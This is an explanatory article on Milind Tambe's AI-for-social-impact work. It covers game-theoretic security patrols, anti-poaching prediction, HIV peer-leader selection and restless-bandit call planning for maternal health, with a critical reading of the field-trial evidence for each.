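# Milind Tambe on responsible AI deployment for underserved communities

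## How Tambe's work moved from airport security to public health

Milind Tambe is a computer scientist who builds software for deciding where scarce help should go. He holds a chair at Harvard University and, when he spoke at the World Bank in 2025, also directed work on "AI for social good" at Google DeepMind. He grew up in Mumbai, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later taught at the University of Southern California. He works on multiagent systems, the branch of AI that studies how independent decision-makers, human or software, cooperate and compete. For about twenty years he has applied that research with police forces, park rangers and health charities.

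Tambe usually calls this work AI for social impact. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang et al., 2020), an article he co-wrote, defines the term in three parts. Researchers in the field must aim at a measurable effect on society and demonstrate it, while other AI researchers can reasonably leave it to others to show, years later, that their methods are useful. They should mainly serve vulnerable groups, "disadvantaged or endangered", that lack the means to commission AI research. And they should take up problems that AI research has neglected, rather than those that companies and governments have always been willing to fund.

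Tambe's projects on airport checkpoints, elephant snares and phone calls to new mothers all address a shortage of what he calls intervention resources. At one point, 60 rangers were patrolling Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, an area of almost 4,000 square kilometres. They could not cover the whole park, so somebody had to choose where to send them, taking into account how other people would behave.

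### One patrol, two targets

In his early work, Tambe used the Stackelberg security game. A defender with far more targets than patrols commits to a probability of guarding each target. An attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, but not what the defender will do on a given day, and then strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. For each side, the expected payoff from an attack on a target guarded with probability *c* is *c* times the payoff if the target is guarded plus (1 − *c*) times the payoff if it is not.

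The lecture slides *AI for social impact* (Tambe, 2022) include an example small enough to work by hand, in which the defender has one patrol and two targets. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker strikes target 1 | Attacker strikes target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards target 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Defender guards target 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

If the defender always guards target 1, the attacker notices and strikes target 2, and the defender has a loss of 1. Always guarding target 2 is worse, because the attacker then strikes target 1 and the defender has a loss of 5.

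Now suppose the defender guards target 1 with probability *p*. The attacker expects −3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 8*p*, from striking target 1 and *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, from striking target 2. Both equal 0.2 when *p* is 0.6, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either target. The defender then expects 0.4 if the attacker strikes target 1 and 0.2 if the attacker strikes target 2, both more than it could expect from any fixed schedule.

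Randomizing is not enough by itself. If the defender tosses a fair coin to decide which target to guard, the attacker goes for target 1 and the defender expects to lose 0.5. The algorithm's whole purpose is to find the right odds, which depend on the payoffs people enter.

### Airports, flights and ferries

The first customer was Los Angeles International Airport. According to the Mittal South Asia Institute's profile *Milind Tambe*, the airport's security chief called in 2007 with a narrow request. Tambe says in the profile that the chief had too few checkpoints and dog teams to cover the several roads into the airport. In his World Bank talk, Tambe said there were eight inbound roads and eight terminals. The airport police feared a repeat of the Glasgow airport attack, with someone driving a truck bomb into a terminal.

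Tambe's group built ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes). Airport safety experts supplied the payoffs for its game-theoretic model, based on how many people an attack could kill at different terminals and times of day. The software solved the game to get probabilities, such as a 0.17 chance that dog patrols would cover terminals 2, 5 and 6 at eight in the morning, and drew each day's schedule from them. Officers still chose which cars to stop. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008), they could also override the schedule, and the software warned them if their changes were making the patrols too predictable.

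The group then built IRIS for the Federal Air Marshal Service in 2009. This was a harder scheduling problem because each marshal's assignment has to form a round trip. Another system, PROTECT, planned the US Coast Guard's boat escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Because ferries move, an attacker can choose to strike at any moment along the route.

Nobody can say whether any of this prevented an attack. Attacks on airports are so rare that one would expect a decade without one even without the software, and nobody can count the attackers whom the checkpoints deterred. Perrault and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and offer indirect evidence. Airport police seized more firearms and drugs after ARMOR arrived, and kept using it for ten years. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful. Coast Guard data showed that patrols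 became less predictable under PROTECT, and the service reported more illicit activity in port with no additional boats.

This evidence is uneven. The Coast Guard's finding on predictability is the most direct, since the mathematics is meant to make patrols unpredictable, but it concerns the patrols and not the attackers. A rise in seizures could come from better-placed checkpoints, more searching, or more guns on the road, and no comparison airport exists to separate these explanations. Tambe also cites a study by outside economists who estimated that the software had saved the US government more than $100 million. That is a sizeable benefit if the estimate holds, but it does not show how many attacks the patrols deterred.

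### Fare dodgers on the Blue Line

The group needed an offence that happens all day long. It found one in fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro, where no turnstile stops a rider without a ticket and officers check fares on trains and platforms. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) are unusually candid in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* about what went wrong first.

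The original system gave officers a fixed sequence of trains and stations. Sheriff's deputies tried it five times and were interrupted on four of them. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless. In simulations of the Metro's Red Line, a 5% chance of delay was enough to ruin this kind of plan. If officers gave up on the schedule once interrupted, the share of riders for whom fare evasion paid off rose from 11.2% to 74.3%.

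So the researchers rebuilt the model as a Markov decision process, a way of planning that accounts for the probability of each outcome of an action. The new plan gave officers an instruction for every station and time, not just those they were supposed to reach. A delayed officer could open a phone app and get a new route from wherever he was.

The comparison ran for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Pairs of officers patrolled the Blue Line for up to two hours a day, using game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on the other 10, without being told which they had. They caught an average of 15.52 fare evaders per 30 minutes with the game-theoretic schedules, counting warnings, citations and arrests, and 9.55 with the random ones, a statistically significant difference. The officers could also abandon an unpromising location and ask for a new route, which they did on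 eight of the ten random days and never on the game-theoretic ones.

This trial is much better evidence than anything from the airport, but it shows less than it may seem to. Random scheduling was a weak baseline, because in the simulations it had left evasion worthwhile for around 80% of riders. Officers could override the random schedule, which made the baseline somewhat stronger, and Delle Fave and colleagues note that most agencies that automate their patrols schedule them this way. The same researchers concede that riders had no time to study the patrols, so the trial could not test the central idea of an attacker who watches and adapts. Captures are also an odd measure of deterrence, since there would be none if a schedule deterred everyone.

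### Snares in Uganda and Cambodia

Anti-poaching work had years of records to draw on, which airport security did not. Rangers log the position of each wire snare they find, and researchers can train a model on those logs. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, divides a park into one-kilometre squares. It estimates the chance that rangers will find signs of poaching in each square, using features such as animal density, past patrols and the distance to rivers, roads and villages. A second component uses game theory to turn those estimates into patrol routes, so that poachers cannot simply move to areas the rangers don't patrol.

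The data are poor because they are reliable only where a snare was found. A square with no recorded snares may not have been searched thoroughly enough. In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, only 0.36% of the records were positive.

Tambe's group had 14 years of data from Uganda and a model that scored well on it in the laboratory. Tambe said in the World Bank talk that this did not convince the Wildlife Conservation Society or the Uganda Wildlife Authority, which wanted a field test. The group picked two areas of nine square kilometres in Queen Elizabeth National Park that rangers seldom visited, and asked the rangers to patrol there for a month. "I had very little hope that this would actually work," Tambe recalled. At first, the rangers emailed daily reports that they had found nothing. Then they found a poached elephant with its tusks cut off, and later a roll of elephant snares and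 ten antelope snares, which they removed.

Perrault and colleagues report that the haul was larger than in 91% of earlier months. But in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues, again including Tambe, call the pilot inconclusive because it had no control group. Rangers sent to any two neglected areas of the park might have found snares.

To address this objection in the next tests, researchers chose only areas that rangers rarely patrolled, had the model rate them by risk, and kept the ratings from the rangers. In his talks, Tambe describes a single six-month test covering 24 areas in each of three parks, but the published trials were less uniform. One covered 27 areas in Queen Elizabeth, another lasted five months in Murchison Falls, and a third ran for four months in Srepok with 15 blocks of nine square kilometres.

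*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami and colleagues, 2017) reports that rangers in Queen Elizabeth found more snares and more snared animals where the model had predicted more. Per kilometre walked, they found ten times as many snares in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. However, Xu and colleagues point out that the model had rated only 9% of the areas as high risk. Their own trials in the other two parks used three risk levels. The table gives their counts for three of the four test periods, and its last column shows the finds divided by the distance patrolled.

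| Test | Risk rating | Squares with poaching signs / squares patrolled | Kilometres patrolled | Finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 / 18 | 71.6 | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 5 / 21 | 31.9 | 15.7 |
| | Low | 2 / 10 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 / 36 | 197.4 | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 7 / 34 | 83.4 | 8.4 |
| | Low | 1 / 13 | 45.1 | 2.2 |
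| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 / 42 | 103.8 | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 5 / 40 | 111.4 | 4.5 |
| | Low | 0 / 36 | 84.1 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues count finds per square, and by that measure finds rose with predicted risk every time. The Srepok result is convincing because rangers covered similar distances at each risk level and found nothing in the low-risk blocks. The Murchison Falls results are harder to interpret because rangers walked much further in the high-risk areas, and more walking turns up more snares. In late 2017, the rate of finds per kilometre there was higher in the low-risk areas, but rangers made only two finds in those areas, too few to conclude much. Xu and colleagues take the extra walking as a sign that the model's predictions matched the rangers' own instincts. If so, it is unclear how much the model added to what the rangers already knew.

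The figure Tambe's audiences are most likely to remember also comes from Srepok. His slides list 101 snares found a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, once rangers were using PAWS. In *AI for Social Good* (2021), a lecture hosted by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, he attributed the snares found to "our predictions".

Rangers removed far more snares than before, which matters because every snare left in place may kill an animal, but the count can't be used to determine how many they would have found anyway. The baseline is also uncertain. Rangers told Xu and colleagues that they normally removed two or three hundred snares a month, which would make 521 roughly a doubling rather than a fivefold rise. The test also began in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that are impassable for the rest of the year. The number of rangers in the park more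 than doubled between 2016 and 2018, and in March some left to help fight illegal logging nearby. Poachers may also have laid more snares. Xu and colleagues rightly conclude from these shifts that a trial needs a comparison built into its design.

The blinded tests do include a comparison, but it is between places. They show that the model can tell riskier areas from safer ones, at least in Queen Elizabeth and Srepok. None of these trials compared rangers following PAWS with rangers following their own plans over the same period, which is the comparison a park manager would most want to see. The trials also did not test the game-theoretic half of the system.

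### From adversaries to beneficiaries

Tambe says his work in public health began in 2015. According to the Mittal South Asia Institute, he had worked on stopping terrorists and wondered whether social networks could keep people from being radicalised. Colleagues in social work thought the same idea could help prevent suicide and HIV. In 2016 he co-founded a centre at the University of Southern California that joined the schools of engineering and social work.

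Its best-known project concerned homeless young people in Los Angeles, whose rate of HIV infection was about ten times that of the housed population. Shelters train a few of them as peer leaders and hope they will pass on what they learn about prevention. The researchers designed an algorithm to choose those leaders. Nobody knows the odds that one friend will inform another, so the algorithm plans against an imaginary opponent, "nature", that sets those odds as unhelpfully as it can. The mathematics was still that of a security game, but no person was trying to defeat the plan, and the model now described the behaviour of the people it was meant to help.

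Researchers could also survey the young people. They recruited 750 in three equal groups: one with peer leaders chosen by the algorithm, one with the most popular youths as leaders, and one with no programme. After a month, condomless anal sex had fallen by more than 30% in the algorithm's group and not at all in the other two. By three months, the group led by popular youths had begun to catch up. Participants reported their own behaviour on a computer, to reduce the temptation to please an interviewer, and the survey measured risky behaviour, not infections. Even so, no equivalent survey exists of terrorists who were deterred from attacking. Tambe later worked with ARMMAN, a Mumbai nonprofit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. The outcome there was whether a woman listened to the messages, which was even easier to record.

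The security agencies that gave Tambe his start do not fit the 2020 definition well. The Coast Guard and the air marshals are part of the US government, which has the means to commission research, and Perrault and colleagues list government interest among the reasons why some problems have never lacked AI funding. The effect on security was never properly measured. Tambe's group did get a clean measurement on the Metro, but Perrault and colleagues concede in the same article that fare evasion has "a limited social impact". The best argument for including the security work is that the problem had been neglected, since as far as ARMOR's authors know, it was the first deployed use of game theory to guide day-to-day security. The conservation projects fit the definition much better. When Tambe's team suggested that wildlife organisations pay for two software engineers to take PAWS worldwide,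 the organisations did not seem to have the money.

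## The stages from data to deployment and the partnerships they need

Tambe's method, which he calls the data-to-deployment pipeline, has four stages. Researchers begin with immersion, in which they visit the people concerned, learn who makes the decisions and gather whatever data exist. Second, they build a predictive model to estimate what they can't observe. Third, they build a prescriptive algorithm to turn those estimates into decisions. Finally, they run field tests to compare the new decisions with existing practice, and deploy the system if the tests go well. The HIV project in Los Angeles got as far as a large field test, and the researchers lacked information at nearly every step.

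### Shelters without a map

The shelters had to decide which homeless young people to train as peer leaders. Computer scientists had worked for more than a decade on a version of this problem called influence maximization. The task is to use a map of who knows whom to find the few people who will spread a message furthest. Tambe's students went to the shelters to apply these methods and found that no such map existed.

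In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) report that in pilot studies, Facebook was a poor substitute for interviews about friendships. Some of the young people did not use it, and many who did had not added the friends they saw at the drop-in centre. Social workers therefore had to rely on interviews, which often took a week or more.

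Even a good choice of leaders could fail, because only about half of those invited to the training came. Some had been arrested, and others had no money for the bus. In the ADM+S lecture, Tambe said an invited youth might send a friend instead.

### How CHANGE picks peer leaders

HEALER, one of the group's early systems for this problem, allowed for no-shows but needed the whole friendship map. Its successor, CHANGE, which Bryan Wilder developed during his doctorate, needs only part of it.

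CHANGE splits a fixed number of interviews in half. In the first half, interviewers ask randomly chosen young people who their friends are. In the second half, they interview one randomly chosen friend from each person's list. People with many friends appear on many lists, so a randomly chosen friend tends to be better connected than a randomly chosen person. The first interviews reach separate parts of the network, and interviewing the friends adds detail about its most connected parts.

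The system then has to choose leaders without knowing how well information spreads. It uses a standard model in which each newly informed person gets one chance to inform each friend and succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.4, a message has a 16% chance of travelling down a chain of two friendships. CHANGE considers values of *p* all the way from 0 to 1 and looks for a group of leaders *S* that does well whichever is correct:

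max over *S* of [ min over *p* of *f*(*S*, *p*) / OPT(*p*) ]

Here *f*(*S*, *p*) is the number of young people the group would inform on average, and OPT(*p*) is the most that any group of the same size could inform. Without the division, the worst case would always be the lowest value of *p*, and the algorithm would optimize only for that value.

In an invented example, the best possible group would inform 10 people if information spreads badly and 60 if it spreads well. Group A would inform 10 and 30, which is 100% and 50% of the best possible. Group B would inform 8 and 48, or 80% in both cases. CHANGE would select group B because its lowest percentage is higher.

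No efficient algorithm can solve this problem in general, even approximately. Like Tambe's patrol schedulers, CHANGE therefore computes probabilities for choosing among groups, then draws several groups at random and keeps the best. Wilder and colleagues prove that their method reaches at least (1 − 1/*e*)², or about 40%, of the best average score that any such set of probabilities could achieve.

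Finally, CHANGE selects leaders in rounds. It assumes that each person invited has a 50% chance of attending, and after each round it picks the next few to complement those who came.

### From the pilots to a trial with 713 young people

*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes an early pilot that followed a single group of 62 young people, 11 of them leaders chosen by an algorithm. After three months, the share who had taken an HIV test in the past six months had risen from 57.9% to 76.3%, but condom use had hardly changed. By then, 24 of the 62 had dropped out.

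The next pilots compared methods, with about 60 young people and 12 leaders for each. Perrault and colleagues report that HEALER's leaders reached around 75% of the other youths, compared with 25% for leaders chosen for popularity. With HEALER, 30–40% of the community began testing for HIV, while nobody did with the popular leaders. CHANGE did as well as HEALER, although interviewers had surveyed only 18% of the network. It seemed to do slightly better, but Tambe told his ADM+S audience that this could be due to chance. The same caution applies to the other comparisons, because each method had its own small group of youths at a different centre.

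The trial that followed is the three-arm study of 750 youths that Tambe describes in his talks. In *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) count 713 participants who completed the first survey. They call the study quasi-experimental, which is a weaker design than "clinical trial" suggests. Three drop-in centres each hosted all three arms in turn, at least six months apart so that new young people could replace the earlier participants. This produced nine separate networks between 2016 and 2018.

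In two arms, the team trained 20% of the youths as leaders, chosen by CHANGE in one arm and for having the most friends in the other. Leaders were paid $60 for a half-day of training and $20 for each check-in over seven weeks. The third arm had only the centres' usual condoms and weekly mobile testing. The table shows the share of participants who reported anal sex without a condom in the past month.

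| Arm | At the start | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders chosen by CHANGE | 24.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Most popular youths as leaders | 38.5% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| No peer leaders | 21.4% | 20.9% | 23.5% |

The difference between the arms' rates of change was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). The 30% reduction Tambe cites in his talks is the fall from 24.0% to 16.8%, about seven percentage points. The best thing about this result is its speed, because homeless young people often move on before a slower programme can help them. By three months, though, the rate had fallen by 10 points in the CHANGE arm and 9 points in the popularity arm. CHANGE looks far better in proportional terms partly because the popularity arm started with a much higher rate.

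That gap at the start is a worry because, with three networks per arm, a few unusual groups of friends could affect the results a lot, even though Rice and colleagues adjusted for differences such as sex, sexual orientation and housing. The researchers also asked the first 54 youths in the popularity arm a different question, and counted them as having had unprotected sex unless they used condoms "almost always". They asked everyone else about the last encounter with each recent partner. This difference may have inflated the popularity arm's starting rate. About a third of participants missed the one-month survey, and 42% missed the three-month one.

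Tambe also tells audiences that CHANGE reduced vaginal sex without a condom. It became less common during the study, but Rice and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms. HIV testing rose in all three arms, also without a significant difference, so the pilot's striking gap in testing did not reappear. The trial is decent evidence that CHANGE's leaders changed one risky behaviour sooner, but it does not support Tambe's broader statement in the World Bank talk that the algorithms are "far more effective" at reducing risk behaviours.

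### Earning trust and turning projects down

All of this depended on people the shelters already knew. Tambe's partner was Eric Rice, a professor of social work at the University of Southern California, whose team recruited the young people and ran the training.

Tambe had to earn that trust himself in Uganda. He told the World Bank that when he first went there to discuss wildlife conservation, a government official predicted that the researchers would take the country's data, publish a paper criticising the government and leave. Tambe calls this "helicopter science". He spent a lot of time persuading the official that his group would stay and deliver results. Visiting parks around the world and working with their staff later became a main part of the job for Lily Xu, one of his doctoral students.

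Long commitments take a lot of resources, so before agreeing to work with a nonprofit, Tambe's group now asks whether the problem is important, whether AI can make a difference to it, and whether the nonprofit has data. The group also asks whether the nonprofit will test a solution in the field and deploy it if the test succeeds, and whether it has the infrastructure to expand the solution.

Tambe learned some of these questions from failures. One organisation wanted help finding lost children. He would have loved to help, but the organisation had done its work by hand and had no data. In another country, a minister was enthusiastic about AI for wildlife conservation, but the rangers told Tambe's team that they just needed better shoes.

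His questions would have revealed the first problem. The second is harder to catch because a minister could have answered yes to all of his questions. Someone has to ask the people who will use the system what is important to them, and accept that they may say they need shoes.

### Working with little data

Turning away every partner without good data would exclude many of the groups Tambe most wants to help. He tells students who complain about the lack of clean datasets that this is simply how such work is. Perrault and colleagues offer four ways to cope:

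- Make data collection part of the deployment plan. A motivated partner can start recording what happens before any algorithm exists.
- Make it part of the research problem, as CHANGE does when it decides whom to interview. The data must cost less to collect than the benefit they bring.
- Choose methods that suit sparse data. Older statistical techniques may beat newer ones that need large datasets.
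- Ask experts or run experiments with human subjects where real data are too rare or sensitive, as in airport security.

CHANGE has no predictive model trained on past cases, because there were none. It uses the sampled friendships and the range of possible values for *p* instead.

Records can be misleading when they leave out health workers' interventions. In Mumbai, Tambe's group worked with phone-based records of whether tuberculosis patients had taken their daily medicine. Patients who missed doses often went on to take their pills regularly, probably because a health worker had noticed and stepped in. A naive model would therefore treat missed doses as a good sign. The group used its knowledge of the health workers' rules to correct for these unrecorded visits. On the city's data, the corrected model identified 21% more high-risk patients than the rules already in use.

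Tambe's latest approach to missing data is to generate it. In the slides *AI and network intervention for HIV prevention*, Tambe (2026) considers how to find people with undiagnosed HIV by testing the contacts of those already tested. Health workers can't see the whole network in advance, so a generative model produces many plausible versions of the unseen part, and an algorithm selects the person who looks most promising to test on average across them. The results so far come from simulations, but the slides point towards a trial in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. That trial is essential because the generated contacts can only be as realistic as the data the model learned from.

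### After the field test

At the World Bank, an audience member asked Tambe how such systems keep working after deployment, when people who don't know computer science have to run them. Tambe called this the major problem in his field. He said researchers publish papers, build prototypes and perhaps run a field test, but "it dies after that".

ARMMAN's system has stayed in operation because Tambe also works at Google, where an engineer deployed it and fixes it when it breaks. Tambe said this can't be a general solution, since most research groups have no such colleague. Doctoral students can't do the job either, because they have their own research to finish and might take months to learn what a cloud engineer can do in days. Tambe has sometimes found an interested master's student, and he would like a global organisation to take on the work.

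Even a well-known project can stall. In 2020, Perrault and colleagues wrote that engineers were integrating PAWS, the anti-poaching system, into software that hundreds of protected areas already used. Five years later, Tambe still described completing the integration as a goal.

Other researchers report similar problems. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people in the field, most of them academics in the United States. The interviewees blamed these problems on short grants, departing students and universities that give little credit for maintenance. One described an HIV prevention project in drop-in centres where a social work research team supplied all the labour, using its own funding. A shelter given only the software could not continue such a programme.

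HelpMum, a nonprofit in Nigeria, is a welcome exception. It wanted to know which mothers should get help bringing their children to be vaccinated. Tambe's group built a model, published a paper and thought its part was over. HelpMum then deployed the model itself without telling the researchers, and later presented the results at a major AI conference. According to Tambe's 2026 slides, the deployment reached 99 community centres and 13,000 beneficiaries.

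Tambe hopes for this from a partner, but it's hard to plan for. HelpMum evidently had people who could turn a research model into a working service, while a homeless shelter may not.

Tambe now hopes large language models will narrow the gap. A nonprofit would describe the change it wants in ordinary language, and the model would rewrite the code. In 2025 he said this work was still mostly in the lab and might be ready for organisations to use in two or three years. They would then need to ask Harvard for help less often, but they would still need money and someone responsible for noticing when the system goes wrong.

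### Do impact and innovation go hand in hand?

Tambe's favourite lesson is that social impact and AI innovation go "hand in hand". He said so at the World Bank, where he first qualified it with "often", and in a 2024 award lecture described in AIhub's *#AAAI2024 invited talk* (2024). The HIV project is a good example. Theorists had assumed that the network and the rate of spread were known and that leaders would always turn up. None of this was true in the shelters, and each failed assumption led to new research.

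In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) accept that such projects are valuable but object that AI conferences most clearly reward work that is both deployed and technically new. A researcher who needs a new algorithm for every paper may steer a charity away from its most pressing problem and towards a more publishable one. The charity might have gained more from a standard tool that its own staff could maintain. Wilder and Zhou want credit for researchers who use existing methods well, and for those whose new methods others later use.

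The interviews suggest that this pressure is real. One participant told Majumdar and colleagues about adding "unnecessary methodological improvements" to get applied work past reviewers. One of the paper's own authors admitted to including trivial theorems for the same reason.

Both papers come from insiders. Bryan Wilder also built CHANGE, and Amulya Yadav, the senior author of the interview study, worked on the HIV project from its early days and co-authored both trial reports. The study's participants also discussed several of Tambe's security systems. These people know the incentives first-hand, so their criticism is worth hearing, but they can't independently confirm one another's experience. Neither paper measures how often the search for novelty harms a partner.

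Some evidence from CHANGE supports the critics. In his 2021 lecture, Tambe called the sampling algorithm "the secret sauce" and described a method that estimates the sizes of communities within the network. Wilder and colleagues had developed a more sophisticated sampling method, but for the system in the trial they chose to interview random youths and their friends. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that, in some networks, recruiting a few more leaders at random may be better than mapping friendships carefully. The trial had no arm with randomly chosen leaders, so nobody knows how much of CHANGE's advantage came from its mathematics.

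Tambe's claim therefore holds up as an account of where his research ideas came from, but it's a poor rule for choosing projects, because a partner's most useful project may need no innovation.

The two sides disagree less about evaluation than they first appear to. Perrault and colleagues also want reviewers to judge this research differently from other AI work, and to give credit for building partnerships, collecting data and running field studies. Wilder and Zhou would add stricter rules for researchers who claim an effect. These researchers should register their planned analysis before collecting data, calculate how many participants they need, and explain why their chosen outcome matters to people's welfare. They should use pilots to test whether a system is workable, not whether it is effective.

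Tambe broke that last rule when he told his 2021 audience that the pilots showed his algorithm to be "clearly far more effective" at spreading information. The larger trial did follow another of the recommendations, to compare whole groups when an algorithm acts on a group, but it had only nine groups. A firmer answer would require many more shelters, randomly assigned to each method, with some picking their peer leaders at random.

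## What the field trials in Indian maternal health showed

Tambe's work in India involved tens of thousands of women, whereas the HIV trial had only nine groups of young people. He worked with ARMMAN, a Mumbai nonprofit whose mMitra programme has sent recorded health messages to more than 3.6 million women. Each woman receives a message of one or two minutes every week until her baby is a year old. *Decisions and Deployment*, a retrospective by Tambe's team (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line.

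Tambe's trials studied how to keep women listening to the messages, because 30–40% of them become low listeners or drop out. The trials did not test whether the messages improve health. He relies on ARMMAN's own trials for that, which he says found 30% more infants tripling their birth weight within a year.

### From a list of dropouts to a plan for calls

ARMMAN can have health workers phone women to encourage them to keep listening. Tambe's group first tried to predict who would need a call. In the ADM+S lecture, he described a test on 18,000 women in 2019 and 2020, in which more than 80% of the women the model flagged dropped out, and the model flagged more than 80% of those who dropped out. In a second test, live calls kept 44% of high-risk women from dropping out, compared with 22% in a control group.

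The predictions were good, but ARMMAN could not use them because about 100,000 of 300,000 women would be at high risk, far too many to phone. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2021 paper on the project, therefore used data from an early pilot to plan calls week by week. In Tambe's later example, mMitra has 200,000 women enrolled at a time, and ARMMAN can call about 1,000 of them a week.

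### How the restless bandit ranks mothers

A bandit problem takes its name from slot machines. A gambler with limited coins must decide which machines to play. In a restless bandit, the machines also change while nobody is playing them, just as mothers can start or stop listening when nobody has called them.

Each week, the model assigns each mother a state, either "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds or "not engaging" otherwise. The first two rows of this table use the probabilities in Tambe's 2026 slides, and the third is an invented case.

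| Mother this week | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listening, easy to persuade | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Already listening | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Not listening, hard to persuade | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The first and third mothers need help equally, but a call helps the first six times as much. The third even gains less than the mother who is already listening. Choosing to maximize listening is therefore an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because the algorithm will leave out some women who need help.

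The gain also lasts beyond the next week. Without further calls, a listener in this example is 60 percentage points more likely than a non-listener to be listening a week later, so 60% of any gain carries over from one week to the next. Calling the first mother therefore adds 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 1.5 extra weeks of listening.

The Whittle index turns this reasoning into a score. Imagine that the planner earns a payment λ in every week it leaves a mother alone. Her index is the smallest payment that would make the planner indifferent between calling her and not calling her:

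W(*s*) = min { λ : *Q*λ(*s*, no call) = *Q*λ(*s*, call) }

Here *s* is the mother's current state, and *Q*λ is the expected total of future listening and payments after each choice. For the first mother, the index is 1.5 if future weeks count as much as the present one. ARMMAN calls the women with the highest indices. Computing each mother's index separately is quick but doesn't always give the best possible plan, which would be computationally intractable to find.

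The probabilities for a new mother are unknown, so the system estimates them from data on earlier mothers. The data in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) include 43 features for each woman, such as her age, income, education and preferred time for calls. In the first version, the researchers sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called. They then used a new mother's registration details to predict her cluster.

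### What the 32% means

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large trial, which began in April 2021. The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of about 7,667. For seven weeks, health workers called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups. They chose the women by Whittle index in one group and by order of enrolment in the other. Women in the third group received a call only if they asked for one. Women in all three groups continued to receive recorded messages, and the callers did not know which group a woman was in.

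The table compares each group that received calls with the group that did not. The per-call figures divide the benefit by 1,575 calls.

| | Called by Whittle index | Called in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of lost listening prevented | 622 | 101 |
| Weeks prevented per call | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Weeks prevented per woman in the group | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Reduction in lost listening | 32.0% | 5.2% |
| *p*-value | 0.044 | 0.740 |

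Tambe rounds the first result to 600 more messages heard. The per-call figure is probably too low as a measure of lasting benefit, because women called near the end had little time to respond before the count stopped.

Tambe also describes the result as a 32% cut in the "drop-off rate". The percentage refers to lost weeks of listening, so it doesn't mean that a third fewer women left the programme. For each week, the researchers subtracted the number of women listening from the number listening at the start, then added up the differences. The total was 1,944 in the control group. An extra 622 woman-weeks of listening would be 32% of that loss, but less than 3% of the roughly 23,700 woman-weeks that the control group listened in all.

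The group whose calls were assigned by Whittle index also started with fewer listeners than the control group, 3,571 against 3,661. Mate and colleagues allowed for this by measuring each group against its own starting level. But a gap of 90 listeners over seven weeks comes to 630 woman-weeks, almost exactly the benefit they reported, so in total the two groups listened about equally.

The calls may still have had an effect, because a group that starts with fewer listeners would probably stay somewhat behind without help. However, some women who happened to miss the starting week would have come back anyway, which makes the results look better for the group with more of them. The researchers' regression adjusted for registration details but not for this difference in starting listeners. The true effect is probably between zero and 622.

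The comparison with rotation is the most important test of the algorithm because it shows whether choosing well matters. Its *p*-value was 0.098, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Tambe's conclusion that "it is important to optimize these service calls" is plausible, but this trial is weak evidence for it.

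### Why a less accurate model can make better decisions

The first system learned to predict mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible, then used those predictions to rank the mothers. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictive model to improve the final ranking.

Suppose ARMMAN can call only one of two mothers, and the true gains from a call are 0.30 for Asha and 0.20 for Bina. One model predicts 0.24 and 0.26. Each prediction is off by 0.06, but the model selects Bina. Another model predicts 0.60 and 0.10, which is much less accurate, but it selects Asha. Training for accuracy aims to reduce all of a model's errors, including those that don't affect who gets a call.

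In decision-focused learning, the computer predicts the probabilities, calculates the Whittle indices and uses past records to estimate how much listening the resulting calls would have produced. It then works backwards through these steps to adjust the model:

d(listening)/d(model) = d(listening)/d(calls) × d(calls)/d(indices) × d(indices)/d(probabilities) × d(probabilities)/d(model)

The records come from calls chosen in other ways, so the estimate of listening is itself uncertain. That made a field trial necessary.

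The researchers randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. The first group received no service calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, using the two-stage method to choose the women in one group and decision-focused learning in the other. This time, the researchers checked that the groups started with similar levels of listening.

Verma and colleagues report that decision-focused learning prevented 560 lost weeks, or 31% of the 1,765 lost in the control group. The two-stage method prevented 181, or 10%, even though its predictions were more accurate. Decision-focused learning prevented 0.31 lost weeks per call, compared with 0.10 for the two-stage method.

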